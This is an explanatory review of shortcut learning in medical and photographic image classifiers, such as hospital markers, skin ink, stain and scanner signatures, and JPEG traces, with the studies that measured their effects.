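| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
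| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set but only 0.805 and 0.733 within each hospital. A network can gain a lot on a mixed set by recognising the hospital, because across the two collections 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80 per cent of those without it came from NIH. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, ranking Mount Sinai above NIH orders them correctly 73 per cent of the time and ties them 25 per cent of the time. Counting half the ties as correct gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that used only the hospital.

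Most of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana probably occurred because the network could no longer raise its score by telling hospitals apart, rather than because it had difficulty with a new hospital. Its score in Indiana was no worse than its scores within Mount Sinai and within NIH. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays had pneumonia, so the 0.815 is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885.

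To test the effect of prevalence, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. With the rates reversed, they were 0.849 and 0.683.

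The researchers deliberately changed the link between hospital and disease, so this is causal evidence that such a link leads a network to use the hospital to predict disease. The gain at the familiar hospitals is far larger than sampling error. The loss in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

The evidence that the pneumonia network used the metal tokens is weaker. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and it correctly identified 99.95 per cent of X-rays from NIH, 99.98 per cent from Mount Sinai and 95.59 per cent from Indiana. Its relevance maps highlighted the token that technicians had placed in the corner of the image. The maps show how a network can recognise a hospital, but they don't show what the pneumonia network used.

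Erasing the tokens might not have helped much. The researchers divided the final feature map of the network that identified hospitals into 49 cells, and on average 36 of them identified an NIH X-ray with at least 95 per cent certainty. Each cell also receives information from surrounding parts of the image, so this doesn't prove that every area contains its own clue to the source, but it suggests that the network had many clues besides the token.

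Shortcuts can remain even when a classifier is trained and tested at a single hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the inpatient wards with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent), so a classifier could use these differences to help predict it.

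Scores can also change between hospitals for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Mount Sinai used a looser standard for the label "pneumonia" than the other two hospitals, applying it to any report in which the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were also too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Zech and colleagues point out that an external score can even be higher than an internal one, for example if a doctor chose clear cases for the external test.

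### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In the Mount Sinai and NIH data, the hospital strongly but imperfectly predicted pneumonia. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams built datasets in which the source perfectly predicted the diagnosis, because all the X-rays with COVID-19 came from one collection and all those without it came from another.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reconstructed a dataset whose positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. They used 408 positive X-rays from GitHub-COVID, a collection compiled from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. They also built a second dataset that should have been less prone to shortcuts, because all its X-rays came from the region of Valencia in Spain. The negatives came from one hospital, through the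 PadChest collection, and the positives from several hospitals, through the BIMCV-COVID-19+ collection.

The network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new pictures from the same sources and 0.76 on the Valencia pictures. The network trained on the Valencia pictures scored 0.995 on that dataset and 0.70 on the first. Guessing gives 0.5, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over chance and the second lost about 60 per cent. DeGrave and colleagues also list a difference that may explain part of the Valencia result. The beam passed through the patient from front to back in 58 per cent of the X-rays in the positive collection and 5 per cent of those in the negative one. Hospitals use this view mainly for patients who can't manage the standard position.

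The researchers checked two other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had a similar gap, so the size of the network didn't explain it. The labels might also have meant different things, because X-rays chosen for publication tend to show visible disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests and included patients with normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

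Relevance maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. To find more differences between the collections, the researchers trained two image-generating networks. The first altered negative X-rays until a separate network could no longer distinguish them from positive ones, and the second did the reverse. Each also had to be able to undo the other's changes, which discouraged unnecessary ones. The two generators changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added and removed side markers and altered the borders.

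The classifiers generally assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes together were enough to change the prediction. This result doesn't show which changes mattered, because the lungs and the markers changed at the same time.

The causal evidence about markers comes from one pair of X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray and changed nothing else. For the negative X-ray, the classifier's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to just under 50 per cent. For the positive X-ray, they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99 per cent. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score more.

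At a threshold of 50 per cent, neither answer would have changed. The swap proves that the marker had a very large effect on the score of this negative X-ray, but a single pair isn't enough to establish how often a marker determines the diagnosis.

The external test may even have overestimated the classifiers' performance. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam just as well in a new collection. If sex and beam direction are linked to COVID-19 in both collections, a classifier that uses them will also do well on the external test.

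Other COVID-19 datasets have less visible clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks designed to respond to only one property of an X-ray. If such a network can separate positive images from negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. In COVIDx, a widely available dataset, sharpness and contrast each separated the two classes. Neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals, including BIMCV. This doesn't contradict the Valencia result, since a test for sharpness can't detect a side marker, and DeGrave and colleagues had taken their negatives from another collection.

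*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes an experiment that, unlike these studies, controlled how strongly a mark was linked to the disease. The researchers added watermarks to X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.992 on test X-rays whose watermarks matched the diagnosis as they had in training. When the researchers reversed the match, the AUC was 0.012, meaning the network put almost every pair of X-rays in the wrong order. On X-rays without added watermarks, it did only slightly worse than a network trained without them, so a test on clean X-rays would have revealed little of its reliance on the watermarks.

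A second network had first learned to match images with text, as CLIP does. It also learned the watermark but relied on it much less, and often gave the right answer when the watermark was associated with the wrong one. With photographs, by contrast, training on captions made encoders more sensitive to lettering. The difference may arise because preserving the watermark does little to help the network match images with text that describes the patient and never the watermark.

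### Ink and rulers around moles

The best causal evidence that a clinical mark can affect a classifier comes from photographs of the same moles before and after someone drew on the skin. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, close-ups taken through a skin microscope.

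The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with a violet surgical marking. They also cropped the marked pictures to leave only the lesion.

| Pictures | Benign moles classified as melanoma | Melanomas missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 of 107 | 1 of 23 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 58 of 107 | 0 of 23 | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 3 of 107 | 0 of 23 | 0.993 |

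The ink more than tripled the false alarms but lowered the AUC much less, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If ink raises the scores of benign and malignant moles alike, their order stays mostly the same, but many benign moles cross the fixed threshold for "melanoma". A developer who looked only at the AUC would have underestimated the harm.

The cropped pictures produced fewer false alarms than the pictures that never had ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink, perhaps by making the mole larger in the frame or cutting out other distractions. Only the comparison between inked and clean skin isolates the ink's effect.

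That comparison doesn't show where the dependence came from. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on melanomas in the training pictures. But ink also adds a dark, irregular shape to the picture, which could have raised the scores even if the training pictures had no such link.

In a related experiment summarised by Physician's Weekly, Winkler's group superimposed scale bars on dermoscopic images. Four of the bars significantly lowered the network's specificity, the share of benign moles it did not mistake for melanomas, to between 0 and 43.9 per cent. The share of melanomas it detected did not change significantly.

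Real rulers are a much weaker clue than those results might suggest. In *Interpretations are useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) made a rough count in images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a common source of training data. About 13 per cent of the cancerous lesions and 5 per cent of the benign ones had some kind of measure beside them. A ruler should therefore multiply the odds of cancer by 2.6, which would raise a 10 per cent chance of cancer to 22 per cent. By comparison, the horse tag in the earlier worked example multiplied the odds by 200.

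Rieger and colleagues report that their networks learned to use rulers in the images. Their evidence is relevance maps, which don't show how many diagnoses a ruler would change.

The parts of the picture outside the lesion can also contain clues to the diagnosis. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed all information about the lesion from the pictures and trained a network on what was left. The network was more accurate than a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance. Like the result from the same-photograph detector for kinship, this shows how well the clues predict the answer, but not how much a network that can see the lesion relies on them.

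### Coloured patches in the ISIC archive

The coloured patches in ISIC pictures are a much stronger clue than the rulers. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) gives the counts for a commonly used selection of 20,394 pictures:

| | With patch | Without patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,349 | 9,532 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,513 |

The patches are colour calibration charts attached to the skin beside the lesion. They could become associated with benign moles if one contributor used the charts and submitted only benign cases, while the malignant cases came from elsewhere.

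A rule based only on whether a picture has a patch would have an AUC of 0.73 on these pictures. Given one benign and one malignant picture, it ranks them correctly whenever the benign one has a patch, which is 47 per cent of the time, and ties them otherwise. A network can therefore score respectably without learning anything about skin cancer.

The most dangerous error is for the network to call a melanoma benign because there is a patch beside it. An ordinary test set can't reveal this error, since the archive selection has no pictures of a melanoma beside a patch. The study that reported the 2023 counts had to create such pictures by pasting patches onto malignant ones, including 479 for the test set.

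*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) examines how the same patches affect a VGG16 network. An editorial summarising the results, *Special Issue on "Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis Using Machine Learning"*, reports that the patches made the network's predictions unreliable. Adding patches to all the images largely removed the shortcut, as expected if the network had been using them to separate the classes.

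*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that EfficientNet-B4, a newer network than VGG16, also learned the patches. Researchers still use skin images to test methods for finding shortcuts. For this purpose, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues added artificial microscope edges and timestamps to ISIC images in *ICON decomposition* (2026).

### Calipers and text on ultrasound

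During a pregnancy scan, the clinician looks for standard planes (specific cross-sections of the head, abdomen and thigh bone) and measures them to estimate the baby's weight. The saved image often shows the plane's name and calipers in a position typical of that measurement. A classifier meant to recognise the plane can use the name or the calipers instead of the anatomy.

Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, compared a network trained on 2,830 marked pictures with networks trained on the same pictures with the marks covered or filled in. The researchers could find the marks automatically because those on the scan itself were yellow. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs.

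| Marks in the training pictures | Marked test pictures | Unmarked test pictures | Unmarked pictures from another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 97.0 | 85.6 | 80.5 |
| Covered with black boxes | 96.3 | 91.7 | 79.2 |
| Filled in from the surrounding pixels | 96.1 | 93.7 | 80.3 |

The first row alone would be weak evidence, because the marked and unmarked test images are different images. Clinicians mark the images they choose for measurement, and these tend to be of higher quality. The marked head images averaged 3.8 on a quality scale from 0 to 10, and the unmarked ones averaged 2.9. A network that ignored the marks might still do worse on the unmarked images.

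The middle columns of the other rows show the causal effect of training with marks. Filling in the marks before training raised accuracy on the same unmarked test pictures by 8 points, so training with marks caused most of the original 11-point gap. Mikolaj and colleagues think lower picture quality may explain the rest.

Covering the marks with black boxes worked less well than filling them in, probably because a box still shows where the marks were. Including some unmarked pictures in training didn't solve the problem either. When 23 per cent of the training pictures had no marks, accuracy on unmarked test pictures was only 87.4 per cent.

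Accuracy hardly changed on the pictures from another country, although they also had no marks. These pictures included earlier stages of pregnancy, and almost half showed something other than the three standard planes, compared with a tenth of the local test pictures. A developer who relied on this external test would have missed the shortcut and might have blamed the low score on marks, which had little to do with it.

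Text and calipers also affected a related segmentation model, which outlines parts of the body. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) compares the model's outlines on the same test images with and without these marks. It also reports that the outlines shifted as marks appeared on a frozen scan. Nothing else in the image had changed, so the marks must have caused the shift.

Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues (2024) found in *BackMix* that networks can use the on-screen information outside the fan-shaped scan to identify which view of the heart an ultrasound image shows. Developers can mask this information without touching the scan, whereas the marks on pregnancy scans lie on top of the anatomy.

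### Marks that carry clinical information

Some marks are useful evidence about a patient. If dermatologists ink only the moles that worry them, the ink reflects an expert's opinion, and a classifier that uses it may be more accurate than one that doesn't. It may even do well in a new hospital where dermatologists do the same. But it would be useless as a second opinion, and it would raise false alarms in a clinic where staff ink every mole before photographing it.

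Chest drains raise a similar problem, although they are part of what the X-ray depicts rather than artifacts. Doctors insert a drain to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and many X-rays labelled with the condition were taken after the drain was inserted. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) cites research showing that classifiers can learn to rely on the drain and then do worse on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

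Whether a classifier may use a mark depends partly on when people will use the classifier. A program that sorts archived ultrasound images could reasonably read their labels, but one that helps a clinician find the right plane during a live scan has to work before any labels or calipers appear on the screen.

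## Scanner, staining and hospital signatures

A developer can crop a ruler out of an image or paint over caliper marks, but can't remove a signal spread over the whole image this way. For example, the network that distinguished Mount Sinai's X-rays from the NIH's could identify the hospital from most parts of the image.

### Where the signals come from

Hospitals use different machines and settings, so their images differ even when the patients are alike. In an X-ray, the tube voltage affects the contrast between bone and soft tissue, and a lower dose makes the image grainier. The detector adds its own blur and noise, and the manufacturer's software then adjusts the brightness and sharpens the edges. A CT scanner computes each slice from measurements taken at many angles, and its reconstruction software can produce sharp but noisy slices or smoother ones.

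Preparing a tissue slide takes several steps, which Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) describe in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. A laboratory either freezes the tissue or preserves it in formalin and embeds it in paraffin, and each method leaves its own artifacts. Staff then cut a thin section and stain it with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The colours depend on the recipe and on how long the tissue sits in each stain. A scanner then digitises the slide with its own calibration and resolution, and the software usually compresses the file. Hospitals also treat different patients, so some of the differences between their slides are biological.

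### Recognising the hospital from a slide

Howard and colleagues studied The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 slide images from hundreds of hospitals and tissue banks. They trained a network for each of six cancers to predict which site had submitted a slide. The average AUC for telling one site's slides from all the others ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer.

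Predicting the site from clinical data such as age, ancestry and tumour stage gave an average AUC of only 0.623, so the patient differences recorded in TCGA can't explain how easily the network recognised the site.

The usual remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts each slide's colours to reduce differences in staining. It lowered the AUC only modestly, and the average stayed above 0.85 for every method and every cancer. Normalisation made the sites' average colours more alike but barely changed the differences in texture, meaning how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related. Converting the slides to greyscale reduced the AUC most. Howard and colleagues warn that this probably also discards some biological information, and that forcing the textures to match would be riskier because texture also reflects the tumour.

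To separate staining from biology, the researchers ran a simulation with breast cancer slides from a single hospital. They artificially changed the staining of target slides and trained a network to pick out the 23 targets from a group of 69. When all 23 were changed, the AUC was 1.00, and the most effective normalisation lowered it only to 0.934. These figures resemble the ones for real sites, which the researchers take as a sign that technical differences matter more than biological ones. The resemblance is only suggestive, since they chose the strength of the artificial stain. They also couldn't fully separate staining from JPEG compression, which may also differ between sites.

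### Splitting by hospital

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 patients to a training set, and 800 of the patients from A have the disease, compared with 200 from B. A model that identifies the hospital perfectly but detects nothing about the disease learns to predict the more common label at each hospital, so it classifies every patient from A as diseased and every patient from B as healthy.

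| Split | What the model learns | Correct answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each hospital's patients in the training set, half in the test set | "Disease" at A, "healthy" at B | 800 of 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Train on A, test on B | "Disease" for everyone | 200 of 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Train on B, test on A | "Healthy" for everyone | 200 of 1,000 | 0.50 |

With the random split, a model that cannot detect the disease is right 80 per cent of the time. Splitting by hospital lowers its AUC to 0.50, the level of chance. Its accuracy falls to 20 per cent because the two hospitals have opposite disease rates. A model that can detect the disease could also lose accuracy under the hospital split if training at A led it to predict the disease too often.

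Adding more hospitals makes a fairer test possible. If hospital C has the same disease rate as A, and D the same as B, a developer can train on A and B and test on C and D, with the disease equally common in both sets. A model that has learned only to tell A's slides from B's will then average 50 per cent accuracy, provided the slides from C and D look no more like A's than like B's.

Howard and colleagues used an optimisation method to find balanced splits of this kind in TCGA. They assigned each site to one of three groups, making the feature they wanted to predict as equally common across the groups as possible. Then they trained on two groups and tested on the third, repeating this until each group had been the test set. For comparison, they did the same with patients divided without regard to site.

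They tested 58 features, including tumour type, mutations, survival and ancestry. Keeping each site's data together in the split lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, and the networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 features they had predicted with the ordinary split.

| Feature | AUC, ordinary split | AUC, sites kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
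| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

Performance fell little or not at all for most features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade, and for some mutations, including *TP53* in breast cancer. For ancestry in breast cancer, it fell to the level of guessing, as expected if the networks had inferred ancestry from the hospital. Howard and colleagues also looked at the University of Chicago, the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with the ordinary split more often misclassified its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry. This check is weak on its own because it included only three patients of European ancestry.

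A lower AUC when data are split by hospital doesn't always mean that the model used a shortcut under the ordinary split. Some of the mutations are rare, so their scores vary a lot by chance. In colorectal cancer, there were too few sites to balance every feature, which may explain part of the drop for mucinous tumours. Splitting by hospital can also hide a real biological pattern that occurs at only one hospital.

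### Testing the encoders used in pathology

Many pathology classifiers are now built on a foundation model, an encoder pretrained without labels on a very large collection of slides. Researchers hoped that training on slides from many laboratories would make these encoders less sensitive to technical differences.

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of them on 2,000 small patches of tissue from five cancers and five medical centres. A simple classifier trained on an encoder's output identified the centre with about 93 to 99 per cent accuracy. To compare this information with the biology, the researchers found the 50 patches with the most similar output to each patch and defined a robustness index:

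R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Both counts are totals over all patches. Only one of the ten encoders, Virchow2, had an index above 1 (1.2). Phikon-v2 had the lowest, at 0.74. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 got the cancer type wrong, the closest neighbours of the wrong type came from the patch's own centre more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

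A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre counts on both sides of this ratio, although it doesn't show which of the two made the patches similar. A later benchmark, PathoROB, therefore counts only neighbours that share one but not the other:

RI = same biology, other centre / (same biology, other centre + other biology, same centre)

For example, suppose 26 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both its cancer type and its centre, 4 share only the cancer type, 14 share only the centre, and 6 share neither. The original index is 30/40, or 0.75. The later index, which runs from 0 to 1, is 4/18, or 0.22.

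According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the later index. Combining stain normalisation with correction of the encoder's output did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped to develop PathoROB, reported in June 2026 that a classifier could identify the hospital from these encoders' output with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. Larger encoders trained on more varied data did best, as did those trained on images together with text. In one of BIFOLD's examples, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

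The later index also leaves things out. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that it ignores any patch whose neighbours all share both properties or neither. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node patches from breast cancer patients, between 54 and 90 per cent of patches dropped out for this reason, depending on the encoder. They instead search further out for every patch, until they have the five nearest patches of each informative kind, and calculate a margin:

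margin = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

Here d₁ is the average distance to patches with the same biology from other centres, and d₂ is the average distance to patches with different biology from the same centre. A negative margin means the centre outweighs the biology around that patch. The table compares four of the encoders. The original index comes from de Jong and colleagues' TCGA patches, and the other columns come from Camelyon.

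| Encoder | Original index | Later index | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 13% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93% |

The measures rank these four in the same order. Seven of the 20 encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested had a negative median. DINOv2, trained on ordinary photographs, had a median of 0.05, higher than 11 of the pathology encoders, although it was worse than all of them at distinguishing tumour from normal tissue. Training on slides evidently led many encoders to separate the centres as well as the tissue.

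Even if an encoder separates the centres, a classifier trained on its output doesn't necessarily use that information. Grisi and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on each encoder's output while gradually strengthening the link between centre and class in the training data. Classifiers generally lost less accuracy when their encoders had higher median margins, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets when the test patches came from centres seen in training.

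*Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in slide preparation and scanning can change a prediction about a patient. The researchers trained classifiers on eight encoders to predict the outcome of colorectal cancer, then tested the classifiers on two slides from each of 2,875 patients. One slide was prepared and scanned in the UK, and the other was prepared in Norway and scanned on five different scanners. On average, two images from the same patient got the same classification about 75 per cent of the time with the encoder Hibou-L, about 82 per cent with Phikon-v2, and 85 to 91 per cent with the other six.

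Some of the disagreement may come from real differences between the two pieces of tissue. But all five scanners scanned the same Norwegian slide, so the scanning must have caused the changes in its prediction. This could happen even if the classifier had not learned a link between scanner and outcome, since a scanner can also accidentally shift the encoder's output in a direction that affects the prediction.

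Scanners also limit what splitting data by hospital can achieve. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) plotted Phikon-v2's output for slides from five Dutch centres. Slides from the three centres that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster, while the other two centres, each with a different scanner, formed separate clusters. If a developer trains on one of the three and tests on another, both sets may contain much the same signature.

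*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that several foundation models were fairly robust to controlled changes of stain and scanner on slides of soft-tissue tumours, particularly when their training included a few slides with varied stains. Filiot and colleagues raised the average robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87 by training them further.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

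In 2024, Hill and colleagues showed that a network can make predictions from an X-ray that have no medical basis. They trained a small standard network to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. The study used more than 25,000 X-rays (Medical Economics, 2024), and the network achieved an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

According to Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, the networks relied on differences between sites and X-ray equipment. In a related study, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), Koback, Hill and colleagues from the same group identified the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with over 95 per cent accuracy. If people near one centre drink less beer than people near another, recognising the centre helps to predict who avoids beer.

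The centre probably wasn't the only clue. With two equally large centres, the centre alone would give an AUC of 0.73 only if 73 per cent of patients at one and 27 per cent at the other avoided beer. A difference that large seems unlikely, so the network may also have inferred something about the patient, such as sex or age. Removing the known clues helped only slightly, and the researchers found that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

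Readers would doubt that a knee X-ray can show whether a patient eats beans, but they might have accepted the same AUC as a discovery if the target had been plausible, such as the future course of arthritis.

### Acquisition settings and race

Networks can also predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, even when doctors can't, as Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. The signal isn't in any one part of the image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work in which a model predicted race with an AUC of 0.77 using only the number of pixels of each shade of grey.

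*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) attributes part of AI models' ability to recognize a patient's race to how staff take the X-rays and how software processes them. One important setting is the view, which is the direction of the beam and the patient's position. For example, if patients of one race more often have X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, the view becomes a clue to race.

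The same differences can affect diagnosis. Earlier research found that classifiers missed disease more often in Black patients. Lotter reduced this underdiagnosis by calibrating the classifier to correct for the technical differences, without using patients' race.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier misses 30 per cent of sick patients on portable X-rays and 10 per cent on standard ones. It then misses 22 per cent of sick patients in a group with 60 per cent portable X-rays, and 14 per cent in a group with 20 per cent portable X-rays. Choosing a separate threshold for each kind of X-ray, so that the classifier misses 15 per cent on both, removes the gap between the groups.

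Lotter's result is evidence that technical differences caused part of the underdiagnosis. It doesn't show that the classifiers inferred a patient's race and used it, since a classifier that responds only to the view could produce the same gap. Other factors may also contribute, as *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* notes that such gaps tend to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and how common each disease is in each group.

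The clues classifiers use to predict race may also be specific to one country. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on American chest X-rays recognised sex and age well in other countries, but that their predictions of race differed substantially from national census figures. This comparison is indirect, because people who get chest X-rays are not a random sample of a country's population. Still, the result fits the idea that the classifiers partly learned how American hospitals take X-rays of different patients.

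## Camera and compression traces in photographs

Ordinary photographs also carry signatures like those of hospital scanners, left by the lens, the sensor and the software that processes the picture.

### What the lens, sensor and software leave behind

Glass bends different colours of light by slightly different amounts. In some cameras this makes the green part of a picture slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. If it is 0.1 per cent smaller, green is misaligned by 2 pixels at an edge 2,000 pixels from the centre, but by only 0.2 pixels at an edge 200 pixels from the centre. This misalignment produces a thin green or magenta fringe, called chromatic aberration, whose width and direction depend on the edge's position in the picture.

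A sensor measures light by counting photons, and the count varies by chance. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the standard deviation is √N, so noise is 10 per cent of the signal at 100 photons and 1 per cent at 10,000. Pictures taken in poor light are therefore noisier, and a higher ISO setting amplifies the noise along with the signal. Pixels also differ slightly in sensitivity, in a pattern that is the same in every picture from that sensor.

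Many cameras and websites then sharpen the picture. A common method exaggerates the difference between a picture and a blurred copy of it:

sharpened = α × original + (1 − α) × blurred

With α = 1, the image doesn't change. With α = 2, a pixel on the bright side of an edge with brightness 200 in the original and 180 in the blurred copy becomes 220. A pixel on the dark side with brightness 100 in the original and 120 in the blurred copy becomes 80. Sharpening therefore leaves a narrow halo along edges.

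Resizing software calculates new pixels from their neighbours. If it doubles the length of a row by inserting the average of each neighbouring pair, the inserted pixels have about 71 per cent as much noise as the originals, so the noise alternates between stronger and weaker along the row. Other interpolation methods leave different patterns.

JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, separates brightness from colour and often stores the colour at half the width and height, because people see less fine detail in colour. It then divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine. Quantisation then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds to a whole number. If a pattern has a strength of 37 and the step size is 10, the file stores 4, and the pattern is decoded with a strength of 40. With a step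 size of 25, the file stores 1, and the decoded strength is 25.

Lower quality settings use larger steps. Across the whole picture, each pattern's strengths cluster around multiples of its step size, which reveals the setting even after decoding. JPEG also rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks don't quite match at their edges, leaving a faint grid with lines eight pixels apart.

### Two networks that used the trace instead of the picture

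The best-known early case of a network using such a trace is in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015), which trained an encoder without labels. The network received two square patches from one photograph and had to predict which of the eight positions around the first patch the second had come from. Placing a cat's ear relative to its face, for example, should have required learning what cats look like. The researchers expected the network to use lines running from one patch into the next, so they left a gap of about half a patch between the two and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

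The network used a different shortcut, colour fringes. When the researchers searched for patches with similar encoder outputs, some patches matched because they had similar fringes. These patches came from the same part of the picture, whatever they showed. Fringes indicate where a patch was relative to the centre of the lens, so a network that can detect this for both patches can solve the puzzle without recognising anything in them.

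To test this, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict a patch's coordinates within the photograph. Its average error was 0.255 on the 10% of pictures where it did best, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting those pictures makes the network look more accurate than it is, since even a weak predictor does well on some pictures. But the researchers also removed the green-magenta component of every colour, which turns a pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 130 and 100 into a grey one with all three at 110. The error on the best 10% rose to 0.321, so the network had been using the fringes.

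A follow-up, *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017), points out that fringes vary between lenses, which makes them an imperfect clue. It removes them by blurring only the colour information.

JPEG's grid caused a similar problem in networks that estimate how far a photograph is rotated from upright. Researchers usually make training examples for this task by rotating upright photographs, which rotates the grid too. The network in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026) had an average error of 2.84 degrees on pictures made this way. The error rose to 24.45 degrees when Woehrer resaved the rotated test pictures as high-quality JPEGs, which added an upright grid over the rotated one.

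Saving a picture again also removes a little detail, so Woehrer ran two controls. In one, the network had to find the angle of rotated noise textures, which have no right way up. The grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so Woehrer counted an answer as correct if it was within 5 degrees of the true angle or of any angle a whole number of quarter turns from it. Random guesses would be correct 11.1 per cent of the time.

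| Noise texture before rotation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Never saved as JPEG | 12.9% |
| JPEG quality 90 | 42.1% |
| JPEG quality 75 | 78.1% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 96.1% |

The other control used photographs with a grid added at 20 degrees to the content. Two networks followed the grid in 97 per cent of these pictures but still chose the correct quadrant in about 90 per cent. They had evidently learned to take the rough angle from the content and the exact angle from the grid.

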